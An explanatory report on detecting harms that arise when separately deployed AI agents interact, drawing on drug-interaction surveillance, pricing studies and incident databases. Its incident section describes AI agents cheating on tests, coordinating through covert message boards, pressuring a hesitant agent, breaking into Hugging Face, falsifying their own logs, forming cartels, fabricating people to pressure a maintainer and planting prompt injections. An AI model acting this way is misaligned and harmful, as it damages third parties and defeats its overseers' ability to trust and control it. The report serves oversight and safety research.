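# Detecting harms that arise only when separately deployed AI systems interact

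## What an interaction harm is and why checks on single systems miss it

An interaction harm is one that occurs more often when two or more AI systems interact than their separate effects explain. In the strict case, it occurs only when they interact. These systems are increasingly AI agents, programs that use a large language model to plan and take actions, such as comparing tariffs or placing orders, towards a goal a person has set. Organisations mostly test their agents one at a time, but after release those agents interact with others that different organisations built and run. Drug regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. Companies mostly test medicines one at a time, but patients take them together, so regulators search large collections of reports for pairs that do more harm than each drug's own effects explain. Whether the same method can work for AI is largely untested.

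*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, describes a hypothetical case in a market such as household energy. A few suppliers sell much the same thing, and many customers let shopping agents choose their supplier. One supplier cuts its price slightly. The agents all react to the same price, so a large part of the market switches at once. The surge in demand leads that supplier to raise its price, the agents move to whichever supplier is now cheapest, that supplier raises its price too, and the cycle repeats. The closest precedent the report offers is the 2010 Flash Crash, which temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off US share values and to which automated trading may have contributed.

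Each system in this market works correctly. A tester will find that a single shopping agent given a list of tariffs picks the cheapest, and that one supplier's pricing software raises the price when orders surge, as the supplier intended. The cycle arises only when both behaviours are present and there are many shopping agents, because one fast switcher among a million slow customers would not move any supplier's price.

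### Harms that need both systems

Many failures that occur while two systems interact are not caused by the interaction. Suppose a traveller's booking agent invents a refund rule while reserving a room through a hotel's agent. If it would have invented the same rule with a human clerk, the hotel's agent did not cause the error, and the booking agent's developer could have found the fault in an ordinary test.

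Coincidence is harder to spot. Suppose that a buyer's agent orders the wrong size once in a hundred orders, that a seller's agent charges the wrong card once in a hundred orders, and that neither error affects the other. About one order in ten thousand will then contain both. Over three million orders that makes some three hundred complaints, each naming the same two systems, and someone who read only the complaints might well suspect the pair. (The numbers are invented.)

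Other harms require both systems. Reid and colleagues point out that two organisations' agents can exchange a structured message with a field labelled "deadline" and interpret that field differently. If the buyer's agent uses it for the day the goods must arrive and the seller's agent uses it for the day they must leave the warehouse, the goods arrive late. Each agent correctly follows its own organisation's convention. If either is paired with an agent that shares its convention, the late deliveries stop.

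Few real harms will be as clear-cut as that, so the definition says "more often" rather than "only". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 orders in 10,000 go wrong when neither of two systems takes part, 20 when only the first does and 30 when only the second does. If the extra risks simply add up, 40 in 10,000 should go wrong when both take part. A rate of 42 would be unremarkable, but a rate of 200 would need explaining. A rate of 60 is harder to interpret because it is exactly what one would expect if the two risks multiplied instead, and there is disagreement about which baseline to use.

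*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) defines "emergent systemic risk" as a collective property that evaluations of single models cannot reveal, that arises from the structure and dynamics of interaction, and that makes the whole system less safe, reliable or accountable. The paper also proposes indicators that could be measured in controlled experiments, such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents, but leaves the experiments for later. Its definition is narrower in one respect than one based on rates, because it excludes a fault that appears occasionally when a system is tested alone and constantly when it interacts with others. A definition based on rates explains less about what interaction is, but it can be checked against a set of reports.

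### Why two safe systems can make an unsafe pair

Systems that each pass their checks can still cause harm when they interact, and not only through bad luck. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warned that a group of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe as a whole, even in the easiest setting, where one organisation controls every agent. Two papers from 2026 make the same point mathematically.

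*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a simple model with two capabilities, one forbidden outcome, and a single rule by which the two capabilities together produce that outcome. Suppose one agent can read customer files but can't send anything outside the company, and another can send messages outside but can't read the files. Neither can leak a file alone, but together they can if the first can pass text to the second. Spera proves that this danger depends on the rule requiring both capabilities. If every new capability follows from a single earlier one, combining two safe sets of capabilities creates no new danger.

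Spera concedes that the underlying mathematics is not new and that security engineers have studied this way of gaining access for decades. Spera also works for a company with a provisional patent on the methods, which is relevant when judging the paper's claims about them. In the paper's empirical study, 42.6% of 900 recorded ordinary multi-tool tasks contained a step that required two or more earlier results together. This suggests that such dependencies are common, but it does not measure how often they cause harm.

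Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, ask whether a list of approved agents is enough to determine which pairs are safe. They construct a set of numbered senders and numbered receivers. Each sender only sends its own number. Each receiver runs a dangerous program if it receives its own number, and otherwise stops. Every agent is safe in isolation, because a sender never runs anything and a receiver that gets no message stops. Sender 4 is also safe when paired with receiver 7, but when it is paired with receiver 4, the receiver runs the dangerous program.

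Suppose a regulator wants a list of agents such that two agents are safe together exactly when both are on it. Sender 4 is safe with receiver 7, and sender 7 is safe with receiver 4, so all four must be on the list. But sender 4 and receiver 4 are dangerous together, so no such list can work, however much the regulator knows about each agent.

A regulator could avoid approving any dangerous pair by keeping a cautious list, such as one with no receivers on it, but this would ban a great many harmless pairs. One could also object that the proof sets a low bar for "safe in isolation", because a competent tester would send each receiver some numbers and see what happened. That is fair, and it amounts to testing the receiver against an imitation partner, which works if the tester happens to try the right number. With real agents, the tester would have to guess a phrasing, a pricing rule or a date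 convention in another company's product, possibly one that does not exist yet. Both papers prove that safe agents can form unsafe pairs, but neither can show how many such pairs there are in practice, which can be learned only by observation.

### What one operator can see

Current testing is not set up to find interaction harms. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025), which announced Hammond, Chan and colleagues' survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), stated that developers build and test today's systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. It added that most of the dynamics in the survey had not yet emerged, so in early 2025 this was largely a warning about the future.

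Reid and colleagues recommend testing the agents together. They note that problems often take many rounds of interaction to develop, so tests made of single questions and answers will miss them. A company can run its own agents together in a sandbox, but it can't do this with a supplier's or a competitor's agents, which it can neither inspect nor borrow. It can build plausible stand-ins, but then the result depends on how closely they behave like the real agents.

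The remaining check is to monitor agents after release, but even a perfect record of one agent can miss an interaction harm. Suppose the operator of a household's shopping agent logs every price the agent retrieves and every action it takes. The log shows that the agent moved the household to the cheapest supplier on Monday, then moved it again on Thursday because that supplier was no longer the cheapest. Each entry is correct, but the log doesn't show that a few hundred thousand other agents did the same on the same days, or that the suppliers' software was responding to them.

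Pooling the logs would help in some cases. Reid and colleagues distinguish cases where the record is incomplete or fragmented, cases where it is complete but the decisive step is hard to pick out, and cases where no decisive step exists because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. Better record-keeping addresses the first two, although joining logs from different organisations requires some shared system of identities. The switching cycle is a case of the third kind, so an investigator could read every log in the market without finding a step that went wrong.

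Rarity is a separate obstacle, even when the harm is plain to see. Suppose a certain pair of agents botches one transaction in 50,000 (an invented rate), and one operator's agent has dealt with that counterpart 20,000 times. The operator should expect to see the failure less than once, and a single case will look like a fluke. A hundred such operators together would have about forty cases, but none of them would have reason to think so unless somebody collected the cases in one place.

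### Who governs the meeting

How hard it is to detect an interaction harm depends on what the organisations involved have agreed beforehand. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, as with an internal help desk, and can inspect, reconfigure or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment, such as an online marketplace, under rules they have all accepted. Open environments have no central authority, an agent may have no reliable information about its counterpart, and any governance comes from standards that participants adopt voluntarily.

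The tier depends on where an organisation chooses to deploy its agents and has little to do with how capable they are. An organisation can also change tier without noticing. For example, a customer-service agent built for human customers falls under singular governance until a customer uses an agent to talk to it. The conversation then includes a system the company does not control.

The harms discussed here arise between separately deployed systems, meaning systems run by different organisations, none of which can inspect or control the others' systems. Such systems are found under federated governance and in open environments, and the prospects for detecting harms differ considerably between the two. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, compares federated governance to a flight from Sydney to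 Singapore, which involves two national regulators but is routine because a shared framework covers both. A marketplace could likewise require every participant to report incidents to the host, or let the host monitor all the agents directly. The open internet has no host to receive such reports or monitor all the agents.

There may be few interaction harms to detect yet. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few had deliberately connected agents to one another, and most public-facing agents had narrow jobs and strict limits. Customers seem to be the ones bringing agents into contact with companies' systems. For example, since January 2026 some Australian cardholders have been able to authorise an AI agent to make purchases through Mastercard's Agent Pay.

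### How drug safety deals with the same gap

Before a medicine goes on sale, its maker tests it on people, typically several hundred to a few thousand. The maker often excludes volunteers who take certain other medicines, to isolate the new one's effect. Makers do study particular combinations they have reason to fear, but they cannot study every combination that patients will eventually take.

Terfenadine, an antihistamine that went on sale in the United States in 1985, is a well-known example. At ordinary doses, the body breaks down nearly all of it before it reaches the heart. Ketoconazole, an antifungal drug, blocks the enzyme that does this. In some patients who took both drugs, terfenadine built up and caused dangerous heart rhythms. Doctors were publishing such cases by around 1990, after years of wide use, and terfenadine left the American market in 1998.

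A doctor who sees one such patient is in much the same position as the operator with one odd transaction. Since the 1960s, regulators have therefore asked doctors, and later patients, to report any harm they suspect a medicine has caused. Each report lists the medicines the patient was taking and describes what happened. Filing a report does not commit anyone to the view that the drug was to blame. Regulators pool the reports in national and international databases.

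These databases contain no reports of the times a drug did no harm, so analysts cannot calculate how often a drug causes a reaction. They can, however, compare shares of reports. If disturbed heart rhythm appears in 2% of the reports that name one drug, 2% of those that name another and 15% of those that name both (invented figures), the pair is worth investigating. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) cites techniques for such comparisons, from simple ratios of proportions to Bayesian neural networks.

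A result of this kind is a signal. The World Health Organization has long used the word for reported information about a possible causal link between a drug and an adverse event, where the link was previously unknown or poorly documented. A signal is a hypothesis that somebody has to check, because there may be another explanation. For example, the people who take both drugs may be sicker to begin with, or a news story may have prompted doctors to report that combination.

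Drug safety work follows a settled order that begins with a report, and AI has a version of that first step. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository accept reports from the public, and the OECD's incident monitor gathers cases from the news media. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) observes that some incidents can be detected only through reports from the people affected.

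The next requirement is an expected count, the number of reports a pair would have attracted if its two members did not interact. For AI, there is very little to base this estimate on. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that raw incident counts combine how often harm occurs per use, how widely people use the systems, and how readily anyone notices and reports the result. It borrows a remedy from disease surveillance, treating the counts as a noisy indication of what phase an incident type is in. Nobody appears to have published an application of drug-interaction statistics to AI incidents.

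Analysts have a signal when the actual count is well above the expected one. A large database produces more signals than anyone can investigate, so analysts triage them, filtering and ranking them and passing the most promising to human reviewers. To confirm a signal, investigators go back to the individual cases, look for a mechanism and, where they can, find out whether the harm stops when one of the two suspects is removed. Someone with the authority to act does so only after a signal is confirmed. For a pair of drugs, the action is usually a warning on the label and occasionally withdrawal from sale. For the shopping agents, it might be a compulsory delay between an agent's decision to switch and the switch itself, one of the controls that Reid and colleagues suggest for slowing such cycles.

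## Recorded harms between AI systems

An old case about petrol prices comes close to an interaction harm between separately deployed systems. The incidents reported in the news in 2026 involved far more capable systems and more alarming conduct, but in each one a single organisation ran all the agents that coordinated.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Around 2017, software that uses machine learning to set petrol prices became widely available to German filling stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied how it affected the stations' margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price. Since August 2013, German stations have had to report each price change to a government office as it happens, so they could use the prices of every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018.

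The researchers had no list of the stations that used the pricing software, so they inferred adoption from changes in how each station set its prices. They used three measures: the number of price changes a day, their average size, and the time the station took to respond to a rival's change. For each measure, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. A single sharp change could have many causes, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017, as the software was coming onto the market.

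Stations that adopt such software may also differ from those that don't. A skilful manager, for instance, might both buy the software and raise margins in other ways. To address this, the economists relied on the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software. A head office that subsidises the software or trains staff to use it makes adoption more likely at all its stations, regardless of who manages them.

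In local markets with just two stations, average margins were no different when only one station adopted the software than when neither did, but they were 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%, higher when both adopted it. There was also no statistically significant change in margins at stations with no competitor in their postcode.

This is close to a pure interaction. If one station's adoption adds nothing, two adoptions should also add nothing, whether separate effects add or multiply, so the whole 3.2 cents must come from the interaction. The comparison also weakens the most obvious innocent explanation, that the software simply predicts demand better, because better predictions should also have helped a station with no competitor or one whose competitor still set prices by hand.

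After both stations adopted pricing programs, each became more likely to answer the other's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. A cut wins few customers if the rival matches it at once, and the more expensive station did become less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs, which fits the idea that the programs had to learn that undercutting is unprofitable. If that is right, a regulator who had tested two such programs together for a few months might have found nothing wrong.

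The size of the effect is uncertain. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) summarised a later version of the study and put the rise in margins at almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all had adopted algorithmic pricing. A Marketing Science Institute notice for a talk by Ershov (MSI, 2024) gave 30%. The later version also used four measures of behaviour and classed only about 20% of stations as adopters. Despite these changes, the published article (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) again found that margins rose in these small markets only where every station had adopted.

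A more serious doubt is that the economists identified adopters by a change in pricing behaviour, and the harm they were looking for is also a change in pricing behaviour. Two neighbouring stations that began reacting to each other more quickly for some other reason could be mistaken for adopters. Using brand-wide adoption reduces that risk but can't remove it, because the economists had to infer brand-wide adoption from the same behaviour.

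It is also unclear how separate the systems were. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they could not observe which software each competitor used, and Harrington (2024) notes that stations across Germany widely adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If two rivals bought from the same supplier, that supplier might have been able to see or influence both, and the case would be closer to one system deployed twice than to two systems interacting. Clark and Ershov therefore want competition authorities to take a census of pricing software. The same problem affects the more than 20 American lawsuits they describe from 2022 and 2023, in which plaintiffs claimed that software from a single company, RealPage, had let landlords coordinate on higher rents.

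In the 2021 estimates, average pump prices rose by 4 cents a litre where both stations adopted algorithmic pricing. That adds €2 to a 50-litre tank, and no driver could have reported it as a harm because it looked like an ordinary increase. The stations were better placed to notice, but they were profiting from it. Economists needed a public record of every price and several years of work to detect the harm.

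### Pricing by language-model agents

The petrol data end in 2018, well before shops could use language models to set prices. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports some newer evidence from Vending Bench Arena, a simulated market in which AI agents run competing businesses. After the AI developer Anthropic trained its Claude models to resist hostile agents, Claude lied to other agents, threatened them, withheld refunds and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this conduct to that training combined with some business-specific training. The conduct disappeared when the company left both out of the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

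Testing a single agent would not have produced this cartel, because a cartel needs at least two members. But the cartel formed in a simulation run by one tester, so no real customer paid its prices, and the result can't establish what different companies' agents would do in a real market.

The petrol stations' pricing programs did not need to exchange messages, because each could watch the other's prices, but agents that agree on a cartel in words leave messages that an investigator can read. Clark and Ershov explain that competition authorities have concentrated on this kind of explicit communication, and that in most countries the law would not reach two companies whose programs had each learned to stop undercutting the other. Cartels between language-model agents might therefore be easier to detect and prosecute than what happened at the German petrol stations, at least while the agents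 write in plain language.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring how well several models with fewer safeguards than its public products could attack software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

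Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and the agents rarely gave up on them. Many looked for ways to cheat instead and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. Two staff members of the AI evaluator METR and the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated independently. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

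Such an agent would probably still have tried to cheat if it had worked alone, but the group got further. Agents divided up the work and shared what they found. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others, which an agent working alone would have no reason to do. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached several milestones that even a single long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached.

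The messages also seem to have drawn agents into the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack accelerated, over 90% quickly joined. One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another then posted an instruction to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

Anderson cautions that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the board may have drawn agents already inclined to misbehave as much as it led agents to misbehave. Testing this would require comparing these agents with others that were stuck on the same tasks but never found the board.

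OpenAI ran all of these agents but took almost two months to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to the board, but those on call decided that the test could continue. In early July, the security team rebuilt the software store after an outage, unintentionally wiping the messages, and agents soon set up a new board. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, after a separate alert on 19 July.

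Some agents had looked for ways to falsify the logs of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An investigator reconstructing an interaction from logs therefore can't assume they are accurate, even when one company holds all of them.

The case is good evidence of a group effect, but the systems were not separately deployed. One organisation ran every agent in the group, and copies of a single unreleased model did most of the damage. The group did encounter another owner's agents, those of the victim, Hugging Face, but these agents reduced the harm. OpenAI credits Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents with detecting and stopping the intrusion on their side.

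### Claude Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute

Later the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

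In the most serious sequence, an AI agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Although the project was real, this was a single-system failure because no other AI system was involved.

One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. Anderson identifies the agents as instances of Mythos 5. The institute was assessing them independently and had not expected them to make contact. It found no real-world harm from any part of the incident, so the contact is evidence that the agents interacted, but not that their interaction caused harm.

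As with OpenAI's agents, one developer made the coordinating agents and one organisation ran them, so the case is limited evidence about systems with different developers and operators. Anderson argues that when one instance of a model goes wrong, other instances are likely to go wrong in the same way. Instances of one model may also be unusually good at finding and following each other's messages. Agents from two developers might cooperate less readily, or interfere with each other and cause a different sort of harm.

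In the same incident, an agent did try to influence other people's AI. It planted hidden instructions where, according to its own reasoning, automated systems might pick them up and carry them out, a technique security researchers call prompt injection. If somebody's coding assistant had obeyed, the harm would have required two systems with different owners, meeting even the strict definition of an interaction harm. It would also have been a recognisable cyberattack, and whoever recorded it might well have named the attacker and left out the assistant.

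The institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained the incident within about an hour. They found it through general security monitoring, because the institute had no system for watching this test as it ran.

Anderson groups the two incidents with an older one that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking pieces and pass them to other Claude agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the campaign as a whole. Here too, a single operator controlled the agents, and that operator intended the harm from the start.

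### How often and how serious

The petrol study comes closest to showing how often a harm occurs. The economists had data on every station, including the many where nothing happened, and could group markets by whether neither, one or both rivals had adopted algorithmic pricing. However, their result covers only one product in one country.

Neither the institute's figures nor OpenAI's can be used to estimate how likely a company's agent and a customer's agent are to cause harm in ordinary use. The institute's 10 runs out of 122 come from a single challenge with open internet access and disabled filters. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. The institute says it can't yet tell how likely such conduct is in other settings. OpenAI's 1,200 agents were a small part of the tens of thousands it launched, also with reduced safeguards.

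Severity is a little easier to judge. The petrol stations quite possibly did the most expensive harm, though it was the least dramatic. If a station sells three million litres a year (an assumed figure), an extra 4 cents a litre costs its customers €120,000 a year. The agents that attacked Hugging Face obtained some private data and extensive access to its servers, though OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. The institute found no damage from Mythos 5 but concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

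Which cases are known also depends on where someone was able to look. OpenAI and the institute each ran all the agents in their own tests, and a German transparency rule put every petrol price on record. Two companies whose agents meet in ordinary business usually have no such shared record. Testing has not made up for this. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) pointed out in a 2025 essay that no framework required AI laboratories to evaluate how their agents interact with those of other laboratories, or even enabled them to. The short list of cases involving agents with different owners is therefore weak evidence that such harms are rare.

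Economists found the petrol harm in price data, and security monitoring exposed the two incidents of July 2026. None of the three discoveries began with a person noticing a harm and filing a report that named two systems. Drug-interaction screening works from such reports, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to copy that approach.

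## Collecting reports that name every system involved

A customer whose shopping agent ordered a birthday present might complain that the app got the date wrong. If the error arose because that agent and the seller's agent interpreted "deadline" differently, the complaint names only one of the two systems involved. An analyst would count it against the shopping agent alone, and a thousand such complaints would make that agent look faulty while the interaction between the two went unnoticed.

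### What a report has to contain

A valid drug-safety report needs only four things: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. Nobody could find an interaction from those four things alone, so the standard forms also have space for every other medicine the patient was taking and when they started and stopped each one. AI has no agreed equivalent. The table matches the main parts of a drug report with what someone would need to record about the late present. The right-hand column is illustrative and does not come from an existing form.

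| What to record | In a drug report | In a report of the late present |
|---|---|---|
| Every product present | All medicines, including those nobody suspects | The shopping agent, the seller's agent and any other AI system that handled the order |
| Exact identity | Brand, active substance, sometimes the batch | Product, version and the base model underneath it |
| Organisation behind it | Manufacturer | The operator of each agent, and its developer if different |
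| Role | Suspected, interacting or merely taken | The same labels, plus what each agent did in the transaction |
| Order of events | Start and stop dates, onset of the reaction | Times of each message, of dispatch and of arrival |
| Harm | A reaction from a standard dictionary | Late delivery, from an agreed list of harms |
| Reporter's suspicion | "One drug may have raised the level of the other" | "The agents seem to mean different things by 'deadline'" |

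The order of events can rule out a system as the cause. If the shopping agent promised the customer the wrong date before it contacted the seller, the seller's agent can't have caused the mistake. This order is easier to establish for AI systems than for drugs, because software can log each message to a fraction of a second, whereas a patient may struggle to remember which month they started a prescription.

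Listing every AI system present is harder than listing a patient's medicines, because the patient can usually bring the boxes to the doctor. One online order might pass through a shopping agent, a search engine, a translation tool, the seller's agent and the bank's fraud detector, but the customer knows about only the shopping agent. A workable rule might be to list only the systems that sent or received information during the task, and to have the operators fill in the ones the customer can't see.

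Even that rule fails for the household-energy market, because a report form can't list several hundred thousand shopping agents. Reports that name pairs of systems suit harms that happen within a single exchange, but harms that build up across a whole market need another kind of evidence, as the petrol prices did.

### Suspected, interacting or merely taken

The international format that regulators and drug companies use to exchange reports gives each medicine a role. A "suspect" drug is one the reporter thinks may have caused the reaction. An "interacting" drug is one the reporter thinks caused it together with another drug. A "concomitant" drug is one the patient was also taking but the reporter does not suspect.

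Counting only the reports labelled "interacting" would miss interactions that nobody knows about yet. A doctor in the late 1980s who saw a disturbed heart rhythm in a patient on terfenadine and ketoconazole had little reason to connect an antifungal with the heart, and might well have marked terfenadine as the suspect and ketoconazole as concomitant. Suppose that 40 reports name both drugs and the same heart problem (the numbers are invented). If the reporters marked the drugs as interacting in four, suspected both separately in six, and suspected only one in 30, counting only the "interacting" reports would miss 36 of the 40.

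A count of every medicine on the form will include some that didn't contribute to the reaction. A popular painkiller, for example, will appear beside almost any reaction because so many patients take it. Analysts can correct for much of this by checking whether the painkiller appears just as often beside other reactions, but they can't recover a drug that the reporter left off the form. It is therefore safer to collect everything, keep the role labels, and run the count both with and without the medicines that nobody suspected.

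*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* proposes a template that is the closest equivalent of such a form for AI. The reporter fills in a block of fields for each system, including its model name, version, level of autonomy and known interactions with other systems, and marks the system as the main contributor or another contributor. Reporters can mark dates and quantities as known, estimated or unknown, and send follow-up reports under the same reference number as they learn more. This suits interactions because a company will often know at first only that some other agent was involved.

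The template would still miss a system like ketoconazole, which contributed to the harm without being suspected, because it covers only systems "whose behaviour may have contributed" in the reporter's view. Adding a third role for systems that were present but not suspected would fix this. The template also has no field for the organisation that ran each system, which an investigator would need to request the rest of the evidence.

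### What AI incident databases record now

The AI Incident Database has the most relevant structure. Its editors turn news articles, court filings and other public documents into a short record of each event, as *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains. Each record has separate fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the "implicated systems", and the last field can hold several systems. An analyst could therefore find every incident that lists two AI products.

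The result would need careful interpretation because the fields do not link each deployer to a particular system, so a record with two of each does not show who ran which system. The guide also describes no field for a system's version or its role in the incident. Implicated systems can include social platforms and office workflows as well as AI, and Atherton and McGregor warn that two names appearing in the same incident shows only that they share a context. Older records may list no system, because editors do not have to reconstruct that field when they correct something else.

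The database's rules also exclude many interaction harms. An incident has to involve more than "ordinary friction", which probably rules out a late birthday present. If a source shows a statistical disparity in prices but no identifiable events, editors should file it as an "issue", a category for potential harms and hazards. The German petrol study would probably count as an issue, even though drivers paid the higher prices.

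Drug-safety systems and the AI Incident Database also count repeated cases differently. In drug safety, ten patients with the same reaction produce ten case reports, and analysts depend on that repetition. The AI Incident Database normally files a repeat with the same system, similar causes and similar harm as a "variant" of the known incident. One entry may also represent many cases. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found 12 entries for 2025 on conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They estimated that these entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 such conversations.

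Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) designed a set of labels for the database that includes a field on interaction between AIs. Two annotators independently classify each incident they cover. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page lists the field as "Was the AI interacting with another AI?", with the note "This happens very rarely but is possible". The note's examples are two chatbots in conversation and two autonomous vehicles in a crash. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* show results for selected fields, such as the sector and the AI's autonomy, but not for this one. No set of labels covers the full database, and even a complete count of interactions would show only that another AI was present, without identifying it or showing whether it contributed to the harm.

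The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has a separate classification, which language models apply. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows 988 classified incidents. Of these, 261 fall under the safety and failures of AI systems, and 253 of those 261 are labelled "lack of capability or robustness". The version on that page has no category for interacting systems, but MIT's researchers later added a subcategory for multi-agent risks, bringing the number of subcategories to 24.

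A count of incidents in that new category would be hard to interpret. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the language model must choose a single subcategory for each incident. If two agents misread each other's dates, the model might reasonably choose "lack of capability", and the statistics would not show the interaction. The category would also mix agents under one operator, like those that attacked Hugging Face, with separately deployed ones. The update suggests that future versions might instead score every category for relevance, so that one incident could count under both headings.

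The same update contains some encouraging evidence about using language models to read reports. Two human experts and eight models classified ten incidents. After the researchers clarified the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the experts' joint verdict at least as well as the experts had originally agreed with each other, on all five sets of labels. The test was small, and the researchers developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents. The task also differed from listing every system in a narrative. Still, a model could probably list the systems in thousands of old reports at little cost, if the narratives mention them.

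The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has gone further on paper by including a question in its 2025 reporting framework about whether an incident involved multiple interacting systems. Its definition of an incident also covers harm from "one or more AI systems". One entry in its news-based monitor, *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges* (2026), covers research on agents whose combined behaviour can cause serious damage. The OECD classifies this entry as a hazard, meaning something that could plausibly lead to an incident, so it is useful as a warning but does not add to a count of cases.

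### Which version, and whose model

Terfenadine was sold as Seldane in the United States and Triludan in Britain. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a Swedish foundation, maintains a drug dictionary that links such brand names to their active substance, so that analysts can count the reports together. This works because the molecule is the same under every brand. Vaccines and other biological medicines are less uniform because a change in manufacturing can alter the product, so under European rules, reports on them should also include the brand name and batch number.

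An AI product is more like the vaccine than the tablet, because two customers who name the same product may have used systems that behave quite differently. The developer may update the product every week, and its behaviour also depends on the instructions, tools and safety filters that the operator has added.

An analyst can miss or detect a problem depending on how finely they label the systems. Suppose a shopping agent and a seller's agent each change every week for 12 weeks. Each week, 20 reports name both agents, and one report in 20 would ordinarily mention late delivery. The table gives the number of late-delivery reports under two hypothetical faults.

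| Fault | Counting one week's versions | Counting all versions together |
|---|---|---|
| Only in week seven's update | 11, where 1 is ordinary | 22, where 12 is ordinary |
| In every version | 3, where 1 is ordinary | 36, where 12 is ordinary |

Fine labels make the faulty update visible, but they split reports of the persistent fault into weekly counts too small to notice. The broad label combines those counts, which reveals the persistent fault but dilutes the reports of the faulty update. If customers update at different times, the counts under fine labels get even smaller, because 12 versions of one agent can then interact with 12 versions of the other, giving 144 version pairs with fewer than two reports each.

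Reports can also be grouped by underlying model. Suppose that five shopping agents and four sellers' agents all run on one company's model, and that each of the 20 product pairs has produced two reports of the same misunderstanding. No pair stands out because they all have the same number of reports. If an analyst relabels all nine products by model, the 40 reports fall into a single combination, the model paired with itself. The analyst would still have to determine whether this is an interaction or one model's fault appearing twice, which requires knowing which model each product uses.

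Operators often do not disclose who developed the system they use. Atherton and McGregor rightly forbid editors to guess the developer from a system's style or market share, so the developer stays unrecorded unless a source names it. They also have editors pair each specific name with a broader class, such as ChatGPT with "chatbots", which lets an analyst count at both levels. A reporting form could extend this to version, product, base model and type of system. It is best to store the finest label available and combine labels only when counting, because nobody can split a broad label afterwards.

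Identifying the products involved could be easier with AI than with medicine. Few patients know the batch number of a tablet they took last month, but an agent's software can attach its version and settings to every message it sends. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends that companies log version identifiers and settings while a system runs, along with every change to its training, filters and access to tools. These details could then be added to a report automatically, without relying on the customer.

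### Joining the records of two organisations

Labels help only if somebody can match the two sides' records of an exchange. The shopping agent's operator may have a complete log of an order but identify the other system only by a web address. The seller has its own log with its own order number. If the customer complains to one company, the other may never hear about it.

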